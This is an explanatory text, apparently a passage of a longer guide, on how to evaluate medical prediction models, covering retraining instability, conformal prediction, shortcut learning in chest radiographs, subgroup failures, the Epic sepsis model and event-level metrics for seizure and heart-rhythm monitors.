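Suppose five versions give a patient risks of 6%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%, and the threshold is 10%. With the usual interpolation between sorted values, the quantiles are 6.2% and 11.9%, so the interval is 5.7 percentage points wide. Three estimates are below the threshold and two are above, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the 10 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 0.6, the maximum for five versions. For 100 versions the maximum is about 0.5, so a flip rate of 0.4 in a real study is close to the worst possible result.

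Miller and Blume first tried the measures on simulated patients whose true risks they knew. With 500 training patients, logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers had almost the same accuracy (73.4% and 73.0%). When each version of a model was trained on a new sample, the average interval for people with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just below the threshold of about 53%, was 26 percentage points wide for the regression and 49 for the network. The flip rates for these people were 0.30 for the regression and 0.40 for the network. For people with a true risk under 20%, the decision almost never changed with either model.

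When the researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the regression gave identical results because its fitting involves no randomness, but the network's interval was still 14 points wide. The researchers describe the seed's effect as comparable to that of new data, which is too strong for this group, where new data gave an interval of 49 points. With 5,000 training patients the two effects were closer, at 9 points for the seed and 15 for new data.

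They then turned to GUSTO-I, the heart attack trial, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The regression and the network again had similar average scores, and the network's estimates again varied more. But the variation was large among high-risk patients, whose risk was far above the threshold of about 7%, so much of it would not have changed the decision. For the patient in the bootstrap example from the same trial, the interval was very wide, from 8% to 58%, but all of it was above 7%. A wide interval therefore matters most when a doctor uses the number itself, for instance to talk to the family, while a high flip rate matters most when the doctor uses only the classification. Miller and Blume add that explanations of a prediction can change from one retraining to the next.

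### Predictive multiplicity in medical images

Equally good models can give the same patient different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues looked for it in 1,500 image classifiers in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). In the main experiment, they paired each of four network designs with each of five kinds of images, from blood cells to chest X-rays. For each pairing, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

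Their agreement score begins with the chance that two randomly chosen copies give a patient the same diagnosis. If $n_c$ of the $M$ copies choose diagnosis $c$, this pairwise prediction agreement is

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{M(M-1)}$$

With two possible diagnoses, it equals one minus the flip rate. Some copies must agree even when the votes are split as evenly as possible, so the researchers subtract that minimum and rescale:

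$$\text{APPA} = \frac{\text{PPA} - \text{PPA}_{\min}}{1 - \text{PPA}_{\min}}$$

If 40 of 50 copies classify a tumour as malignant and 10 as benign, PPA is 0.67, its lowest possible value is 0.49 and the adjusted score is 0.36. An adjusted score of 1 means that all 50 copies agree.

An image scores below 1 if even one of the 50 copies of a model gives a different prediction from the rest. The share of such images ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Two randomly chosen copies of that ultrasound model still agreed on 89% of images.

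Some of the disagreement among the "equally good" copies was between better and worse models that the usual comparison could not tell apart. On breast ultrasound, the copies' accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points, but the test set had only 156 images, too few to show that the difference was real. On abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the copies of one design were indistinguishable from the best copy under a more sensitive test, which compares two models image by image. A hospital with a small test set has the same difficulty telling better models from worse ones.

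Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger version of one network. On retinal scans, the larger version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. Where accuracy did not improve, agreement hardly changed. This fits the results of Miller and Blume, whose neural networks were less stable than regression and no more accurate. Extra flexibility seems worth having only when it improves the predictions.

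### Conformal prediction

Retraining shows how much a prediction varies but doesn't guarantee that it is right. Conformal prediction produces a set of diagnoses, rather than a single one, that is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version. For example, if a trained model gives probabilities for benign tumour, borderline tumour and invasive cancer, the set for one patient might contain borderline tumour and invasive cancer.

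1. Collect patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not see in training, say 99 of them. These are the calibration patients.
2. Give each a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of calibration patients and $\alpha$ the tolerated error rate. With 99 patients and a 10% error rate, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
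4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a woman 55% for benign, 35% for borderline and 10% for invasive cancer, her set contains benign and borderline. If she comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. Her set contains the correct diagnosis in 90 of those positions, which gives the 90% guarantee. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a useless model's sets are too large to help anyone.

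The woman's prediction set leaves out invasive cancer, although a surgeon with a 10% threshold would act on a 10% chance of it. Coverage treats all errors alike, so a 90% set cannot replace a decision threshold. As *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) points out, the set also describes the outcome, not the risk. For a man with a 30% risk of a heart attack, a 90% set will often contain both "heart attack" and "no heart attack", which does not help a doctor judge whether the 30% is reliable.

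### Why the guarantee is an average

When a model's prediction ranges are right 90% of the time, that rate is an average across patients. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, giving a range that is right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right 95% of the time overall, if they were right often enough for older patients.

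Earlier researchers proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees coverage for every individual must give infinitely wide ranges for measurements such as blood pressure. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ranges with 99.5% coverage overall meet it, because even if all the errors fell on one tenth of the patients, only 5% of that tenth would get a wrong range. But such ranges are very wide, and Barber's team proved that no method can do essentially better. A method can still guarantee coverage for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance.

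*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 90% prediction bands on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The bands met their target on average, but in one cohort they covered only 33 of 40 visits by people with severe symptoms, three short of the target, which could be chance. Across all the groups at high clinical risk, however, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points, while groups defined by age, sex, education or race showed no shortfall on average. Separate bands for the severely ill covered only 31 of the 40 visits, because too few such patients were available for calibration. With five calibration patients, for example, a band as wide as the largest error among them has only a five in six chance of covering a sixth patient. Pooling more calibration data and setting a minimum width raised coverage to 36 of 40, but the bands were then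 about twice as wide as the general ones.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration patients, and a hospital usually has only one set. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a classifier of colon tissue many times with a target coverage of 90%. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the attempts gave coverage below 85%. The problem disappeared only with 200 calibration images.

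Finally, the new patients must come from the same population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney disease models reached 90% coverage on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from another database, coverage fell sharply for all five, from 97% to about 21% for the random forest. An evaluator should therefore ask for coverage in the local population and in the groups that matter there. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes with free software for checking how coverage varies with patients' features.

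### Abstention and unfamiliar patients

If a prediction is too uncertain, the system can withhold it and pass the case to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a rule under which a group of two, five or ten networks gives a diagnosis only when all of them agree. The diagnoses given were more often correct, and in most cases a second group of networks was more likely to confirm them. However, more patients get no diagnosis, and the rule doesn't catch errors that all the networks share. Some chest X-rays were consistently misclassified regardless of the number of networks used.

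Other rules use the patient's own interval. Riley and colleagues describe a model of acute care use after chemotherapy whose developers suggested collecting more information before classifying patients with intervals that included the 20% threshold. In that study, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others, so such a rule could leave them without an answer more often. Evaluators should report who gets no prediction, as well as how accurate the remaining predictions are.

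Barreñada and colleagues suggest withholding a prediction when its effective sample size is below 10. The effective sample size is the number of patients with identical inputs whose average outcome would be as precise as the model's estimate. A minimum of 10 is a modest requirement, because for an estimated risk of 10% it still allows a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points.

Models can agree and still be wrong about a patient who is unlike anyone in the training data, since they may all extrapolate in the same way. A separate check can compare the patient's inputs with those of earlier patients. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one such check as an extension of conformal prediction. The developer scores how unusual each calibration patient is and flags a new patient whose score exceeds, say, 95% of theirs. This limits false alarms to about 5% of familiar patients but doesn't guarantee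 that unfamiliar ones will be caught. The check can also miss a patient whose inputs look ordinary but come from a hospital where the same values mean something different.

### What this means for doctors and patients

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model which improves outcomes across a population is worth using even if its individual estimates are uncertain. The benefit of ADNEX is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women. That benefit would still be real even if another, equally good model spared different women.

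In decision theory, the expected gain from treating a patient, on which net benefit is based, rises in a straight line with the patient's risk. If the risk is uncertain, the expected gain therefore depends only on the average risk, however wide the interval. Uncertainty can still change the decision by shifting that average. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk were 5% or more. The fitted equation put his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models was 4.7%, which favours no biopsy.

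The width of the interval matters when deciding whether to act now or find out more first. A hospital choosing a policy for thousands of patients can reasonably rely on net benefit, but a patient whose estimate is close to the threshold may prefer another test or a second opinion. She needs to be told how uncertain the estimate is to know whether to ask for one.

Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was. A representative of people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's figure of a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable it could have been. Others object that a risk is hard enough to understand without an interval around it, and that the interval may cause anxiety or reduce trust in doctors. Riley and colleagues want every model to come with a measure of uncertainty, but they leave doctors to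 judge when to discuss it. Patients may also respond differently to the same interval. If the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old man with several other illnesses may be happy to skip the biopsy, while a 40-year-old may want more tests.

An interval printed beside the estimate can also mislead a patient. If it comes from resampling alone, it may be 4 percentage points wide when the full uncertainty is closer to 39, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. A doctor can avoid false precision by describing the group: "Of 100 women with test results like yours, we would expect about 14 to have cancer." If the threshold is 10%, the doctor can add that another good model might have put her below it.

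## Finding what a model relies on and which patients it fails

Comparing retrained versions of a model will not reveal a mistake that they all make. Evaluators have to find out which patients the model gets wrong and which features of the input cause the errors. They can then describe the model's weaknesses, for example that it often misses untreated collapsed lungs, so that a doctor can keep them in mind when such a patient arrives.

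### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020 many developers reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, but they had often taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this set-up to see what a network learns from it. Their positive images came from an existing collection of 408 radiographs gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from an archive of 112,120 radiographs at a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as how the images were cropped, then separates the positive images from the negative ones. Such a difference is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

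The network did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, and it remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others led to a similar loss, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

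Saliency maps suggested that the network was using the letters that mark the left or right side of a radiograph. The researchers checked this by editing one feature at a time:

1. Take one positive and one negative image and swap their markers, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. Record how much the network's output changes for each image.
3. Swap 1,000 random patches of the same size, to learn how much any edit of that size changes the output.
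4. Compare the two results.

The new marker multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280. None of the random swaps had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results from individual images show that the network can use such features, but not how often they determine a diagnosis.

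External validation, which tests a model on patients from another place, exposed the problem here, but it can miss shortcuts that exist in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use sex to predict the disease and still perform well at the second hospital.

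Later audits examined the datasets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a classifier can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcuts are not specific to COVID-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

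### Hidden subgroups among collapsed lungs

A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detects 14 conditions in chest radiographs. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

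| Collapsed lungs | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Because 80% of the cases had been treated with a drain, the average mostly reflected how well the network worked on treated patients. The network worked best on these patients, who needed it least because a treated collapsed lung is usually harmless, whereas an untreated one can kill.

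The drains also helped to explain why earlier studies had reported that networks detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains were not equally common in men and women. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in detection was no longer significant. Only adding more images of the disadvantaged sex might have left the cause in place.

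The problem persists in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) audited models that process both images and text and found that they performed well on average but very poorly on particular diagnoses. The audit used the same mix of diagnoses and labels for every demographic group, so that harder cases in one group would not be mistaken for bias. It repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because the labels in the older dataset came from written reports.

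### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, released a regression model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three external validations and found an AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a recall of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

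The model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so she learns nothing new from an alert based on the order. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the model performed before doctors acted. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and varied which predictions counted in the evaluation. It treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

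| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

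The Epic model's use of doctors' orders explains only part of the fall in its AUROC, because early predictions also rest on less data. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that ignored orders, and its AUROC also fell under the stricter test, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the Epic model lost the same 0.09 for lack of data, its use of orders would account for about 0.06 of its fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations, using the model with different workflows, had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

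Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured against the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, so the second version does much better than the first before doctors act.

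At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%, so most alerts were still false alarms. The study left out up to 30% of a site's sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Doctors also saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that the study used to define sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is.

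In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this last problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, without showing doctors the scores. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't fall when they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. At Wong's four sites, the lactate order made little difference. Each hospital therefore has to decide which order is the first sign that its doctors suspect sepsis, and repeat the test on its own data. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

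### Error tables by subgroup

In 2022 Liu, Glocker and colleagues combined checks like these into a procedure called the medical algorithmic audit. The auditors describe the clinical task and list what could go wrong and how it would harm patients. They then test the system by looking for patterns in its errors, comparing its performance between subgroups, and altering inputs to provoke mistakes. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is the plan for a review that will count how many randomized trials of AI devices report error analyses and subgroup analyses.

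A subgroup comparison starts with a table. This one uses the figures from Dutta and colleagues, split by how the patient came into hospital:

| Route | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, not admitted | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 (0.91–0.94) |
| Emergency department, then admitted | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 (0.74–0.76) |
| Direct admission | 8,983 | 919 | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
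| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 210 | 0.84 (0.80–0.86) |
| Admitted from obstetrics | 1,397 | 1 | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |
| All | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |

The model's AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 70% of the people without sepsis were never admitted. Many of them were probably much less ill, so they were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. A doctor on a ward has to choose among admitted patients, for whom the model is less helpful.

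The interval in the obstetrics row looks very precise, but the group is small and had only one patient with sepsis. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling the encounters, which cannot produce a second, different case. Under another definition of sepsis, the group again had one case, and the AUROC was 0.04.

Even a small group of cases can reveal a real failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994 and an overall recall of 98%. For the 38 subtle fractures, recall was only 90%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from about 76% to 96%, but even 96% is below the overall recall.

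The more groups an evaluator checks, the more likely it is that the model will appear to fail in one by chance. If a model works equally well in 20 separate groups and the evaluator tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ significantly. A poor result in one group therefore needs a second test on new patients from that group.

### Automatic subgroup search

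A table can contain only the groups that someone thought of. Algorithms can search for others, and the method that Oakden-Rayner's team tried is simple:

1. Run all test images of patients with the condition through the network, and keep the list of numbers it computes for each image just before the final output. Images with similar lists look alike to the network.
2. Sort the images into clusters with similar lists, first two clusters, then three, four and five.
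3. Each time, consider only clusters of more than 100 images, and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the pairs found, keep the one whose clusters are furthest apart, and ask a doctor what distinguishes the images.

Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The algorithm had separated treated from untreated patients without any label for drains. On bone and joint radiographs, the same method failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

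*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as small variations in how a scanner produced them, so images that differ only in this way may not form a cluster, even if the network does worse on some of them.

### Counterfactual images reviewed by doctors

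In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used generative AI to change features such as skin texture in photographs, which an evaluator can't cut out like a marker on a radiograph. They audited five skin-lesion classifiers, including two consumer smartphone apps, on distinguishing melanoma from harmless lookalikes.

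1. Train an image generator alongside the classifier. The generator learns to change a photograph so that the classifier's output changes, while keeping the picture realistic and close to the original. The researchers adapted the training so that the generator would alter only features that affect the output.
2. For each photograph, generate one version that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant.
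3. Discard pairs that do not fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, and pairs with visible flaws.
4. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who do not know how the classifier rated each image. Working independently, they choose the image that looks more like melanoma and list the differences.
5. Count how often each difference occurs and whether it goes with the benign or the malignant version.

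The most frequent difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists noted in most pairs. A darker lesion nearly always pushed the output towards melanoma, which agrees with medical practice. But the classifiers also responded to hair, skin texture and a pink tint in the surrounding skin. The researchers found no dermatological literature establishing these background features as common signs of melanoma.

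The researchers tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making images pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' reviews had indicated. Lighting or a camera setting could therefore affect the result for the same lesion. The researchers could not test most of the other features this way, because no reliable method exists for changing only the pattern of pigment, for example.

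Darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant versions for all five classifiers. This could mean the classifiers are biased against people with dark skin, but the generator may have mixed up skin tone and lighting, and the images cannot show which mattered. The counts also do not measure how strongly a feature affects the output, because they depend on how common the feature is and how easily a dermatologist notices it.

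Generated images have since improved. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes retinal images that eye specialists could hardly tell from real ones. Realistic images are easier to review, but evaluators still need tests like the colour shift to confirm that a feature affects the classifier.

### Splitting a performance drop between two hospitals

Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first Epic model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients may be harder to assess at any hospital. Or patients with the same recorded data may have different outcomes at different hospitals, for instance because the hospitals treat or measure them differently.

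*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula for separating these two causes. Let $r_0(x)$ be the model's error rate at the original hospital among patients with inputs $x$, and $r_1(x)$ its error rate among such patients at the new hospital. Let $q_0(x)$ and $q_1(x)$ be the shares of each hospital's patients who have those inputs. The overall error rates are then $R_0 = \sum_x q_0(x)\,r_0(x)$ and $R_1 = \sum_x q_1(x)\,r_1(x)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x q_1(x)\,r_0(x)$, the error rate the new hospital would have if its patients were no harder than similar patients at the original one, gives

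$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_x \big(q_1(x) - q_0(x)\big)\,r_0(x)}_{\text{different patients}} + \underbrace{\sum_x q_1(x)\,\big(r_1(x) - r_0(x)\big)}_{\text{different relation of inputs to outcome}}$$

Suppose the only input that matters is whether a patient has several other illnesses:

| Other illnesses | Share of patients, original | Share of patients, new | Error rate, original | Error rate, new |
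|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or few | 80% | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Several | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 8% | 18% |

If the original error rates held for the new hospital's patients, the overall error rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12.5%. The different mix of patients therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 10 percentage points, and the changed relation accounts for the other 5.5. Refitting the model on local data might remove some of the 5.5 points. The 4.5 points are harder to remove, because the model already did badly on such patients at the original hospital and may need better inputs for them.

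The split depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the new error rates to the original hospital's patients would give an overall error rate of 10.8%, so the changed relation would account for 2.8 points and the patient mix for 7.2. Both calculations are valid, so an evaluator should state which one they used.

If the new hospital performs transplants and the original one does not, the original hospital has no error rate for transplant patients. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares how inputs relate to outcomes only among the kinds of patients that both hospitals have. It attributes the rest of the drop in performance to the difference in patients.

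The split can also be uneven across groups. In the example, patients with several illnesses account for 5 of the 5.5 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method that searches for such groups and then for the variables that explain their decline. A clinical expert first sets a minimum group size and a minimum decline, so that the search ignores trivial differences. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of inputs whose relation to the outcome must change to recover the lost performance. It cites evidence that changes in this relation are the main cause of many performance drops.

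Some of those changed relations may really be unrecorded differences in patients. If neither hospital in the example had recorded other illnesses, all patients would look the same to the evaluator, and the formula would attribute the whole 10 points to a changed relation.

Missing records limit subgroup tables in the same way. *Real-World Validation of PinPoint Blood Tests in the NHS* (2026) evaluated a test that estimates cancer risk in patients urgently referred by British family doctors. Ethnicity was not recorded for many patients in most of the groups studied, so the evaluation could not support any conclusions about it. The chest drains were also missing from the dataset's labels, and the radiologist found them only by looking at the images the network had got wrong.

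## Evaluating models that monitor people continuously

A model that monitors a patient for days produces thousands of outputs, whereas a risk calculator gives one estimate per visit. The monitoring model's recall and precision depend on whether the evaluator counts stretches of time, medical events or people.

### Windows, events and people

Suppose a wearable checks for epileptic seizures once a minute with a specificity of 99%. A day has 1,440 one-minute windows, so a wearer who has no seizures gets about 14 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a specificity of about 99.998%.

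Suppose a patient wears the device for ten days and has five seizures of two minutes each. The device flags both minutes of two seizures, one minute of two others and neither minute of the fifth. It also flags 144 seizure-free minutes, in 24 separate runs of six minutes each.

| What the evaluator counts | Recall | Precision | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute windows | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 150 (4%) | 14.4 |
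| Events | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 2.4 |
| People | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | none |

Counting people makes the device look perfect, but over ten days it would flag practically every healthy wearer too.

Event-level measures are the most useful for people who respond to alarms. Event-level recall is the share of events that overlap with an alarm. The false alarm rate is the number of alarms without an event, divided by the days of monitoring. Warning time runs from the start of the alarm to the start of the event. Evaluators can calculate it only for events the monitor detected, so a monitor that misses every sudden event may still have a long average warning time.

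Counting events requires rules, and *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard set for detecting seizures from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Any overlap between an alarm and a seizure counts as a detection, with a tolerance of 30 seconds before the seizure and 60 seconds after it. Alarms less than 90 seconds apart merge into one, and alarms longer than five minutes split into several. The standard also includes a separate score that compares the output with the expert's labels second by second. On one public dataset, one model had a recall of 37% by event and 11% by second.

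Dan and colleagues leave out specificity and accuracy because seizures are so rare that both scores are extremely high when computed second by second, and because a day has no definite number of "non-seizures" to count. The researchers call their time limits somewhat arbitrary. An alarm that summons a nurse may need stricter limits than software that marks recordings for later review.

### Irregular pulse detection on a watch

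The Apple Watch also looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It takes pulse recordings of about a minute and notifies the wearer if five out of six within 48 hours are irregular. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) followed 419,297 users, of whom 0.52% received a notification. The researchers mailed notified users ECG patches, which record the heart's electrical activity, and 450 returned one with usable data.

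While people wore both devices, the patch showed atrial fibrillation during 71% of the irregular pulse recordings and 84% of the notifications. Requiring several irregular recordings before a notification evidently removed some false alarms. The patch detected atrial fibrillation at some point in only 34% of the 450 people, but the other 66% had not necessarily received false alarms, because the rhythm can come and go and people wore the patch only after their first notification. The study could not measure recall because it had no comparable patch data from people without a notification.

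### The same person in training and test data

Suppose researchers make 100 voice recordings of each of 20 people, ten of whom have depression. If they divide the 2,000 recordings at random, nearly everyone will have recordings in both the training and the test data. A model can then learn to identify each voice and assign that person's label. Even if depression had no effect on the voice, the model could score close to 100% on the test data, but it would do no better than chance on new people. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training.

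In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017), Saeb, Lonini and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had divided the data by recording instead of by person. Shafiezadeh and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of dividing data this way on a model that predicts seizures from EEG. When they tested the model only on patients who were not in the training data, its accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50%.

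Reviewers now check that studies keep each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) excluded studies that did not. This separation is only a minimum requirement. Of the 37 remaining evaluations, 32% tested the model on an independently collected dataset and 8% tested it in a real-world setting.

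A model personalized to one patient has to train on that patient's data. The SzCORE standard divides the recordings by time so that the model doesn't train on later hours, which a real monitor could not have seen. In the standard's benchmark, the model trains on at least five hours that include a seizure and is tested on the next hour. That hour is then added to the training data, and the process repeats until the recording ends.

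### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even with the data properly divided, a model can score well by telling people apart without detecting any change in them. Imagine two patients with 100 windows each. Patient A is in pain in 90 of them and patient B in 10. A model outputs 0.9 for every window of A and 0.1 for every window of B. Counting ties as half, its AUROC over all 200 windows is

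$$\frac{90 \times 90 + \tfrac{1}{2}(90 \times 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 90)}{100 \times 100} = 0.90$$

If the evaluator compares only windows from the same patient, the AUROC is 0.5 because the model gives every window the same score. A nurse may be able to use the model to decide which patient needs more attention, but not to detect when a patient is in pain. To test whether a monitor detects change, evaluators should therefore calculate AUROC within each person and report how it varies between people.

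Training on a person's own earlier data can help a model detect such changes. On the public dataset mentioned above, the SzCORE benchmark's random forest caught 37% of seizures when trained on other people and 74% when trained on the patient's own earlier recordings, with about 1.6 false alarms a day in both cases. On a second dataset, recall rose from 33% to 63%, but false alarms rose from 1.7 to 4.6 a day. The two versions were not tested on exactly the same hours, and a personal model needs at least one recorded seizure from the patient.

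### Seizure detectors on unseen patients

Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, applied the SzCORE rules to 28 algorithms. Developers submitted finished programs, which the organizers ran on 4,360 hours of private EEG recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three specialists had marked 398 seizures. The organizers scored each patient separately and averaged the results. Four of the algorithms show the range:

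| Algorithm | Event-level recall | Precision | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner by F1) | 37% | 29% | 1.3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 290 |

STORM's recall is less impressive than it looks. The scoring rules cut long alarms into five-minute pieces, so an alarm that never stopped would be split into 288 pieces a day and would have about the same recall.

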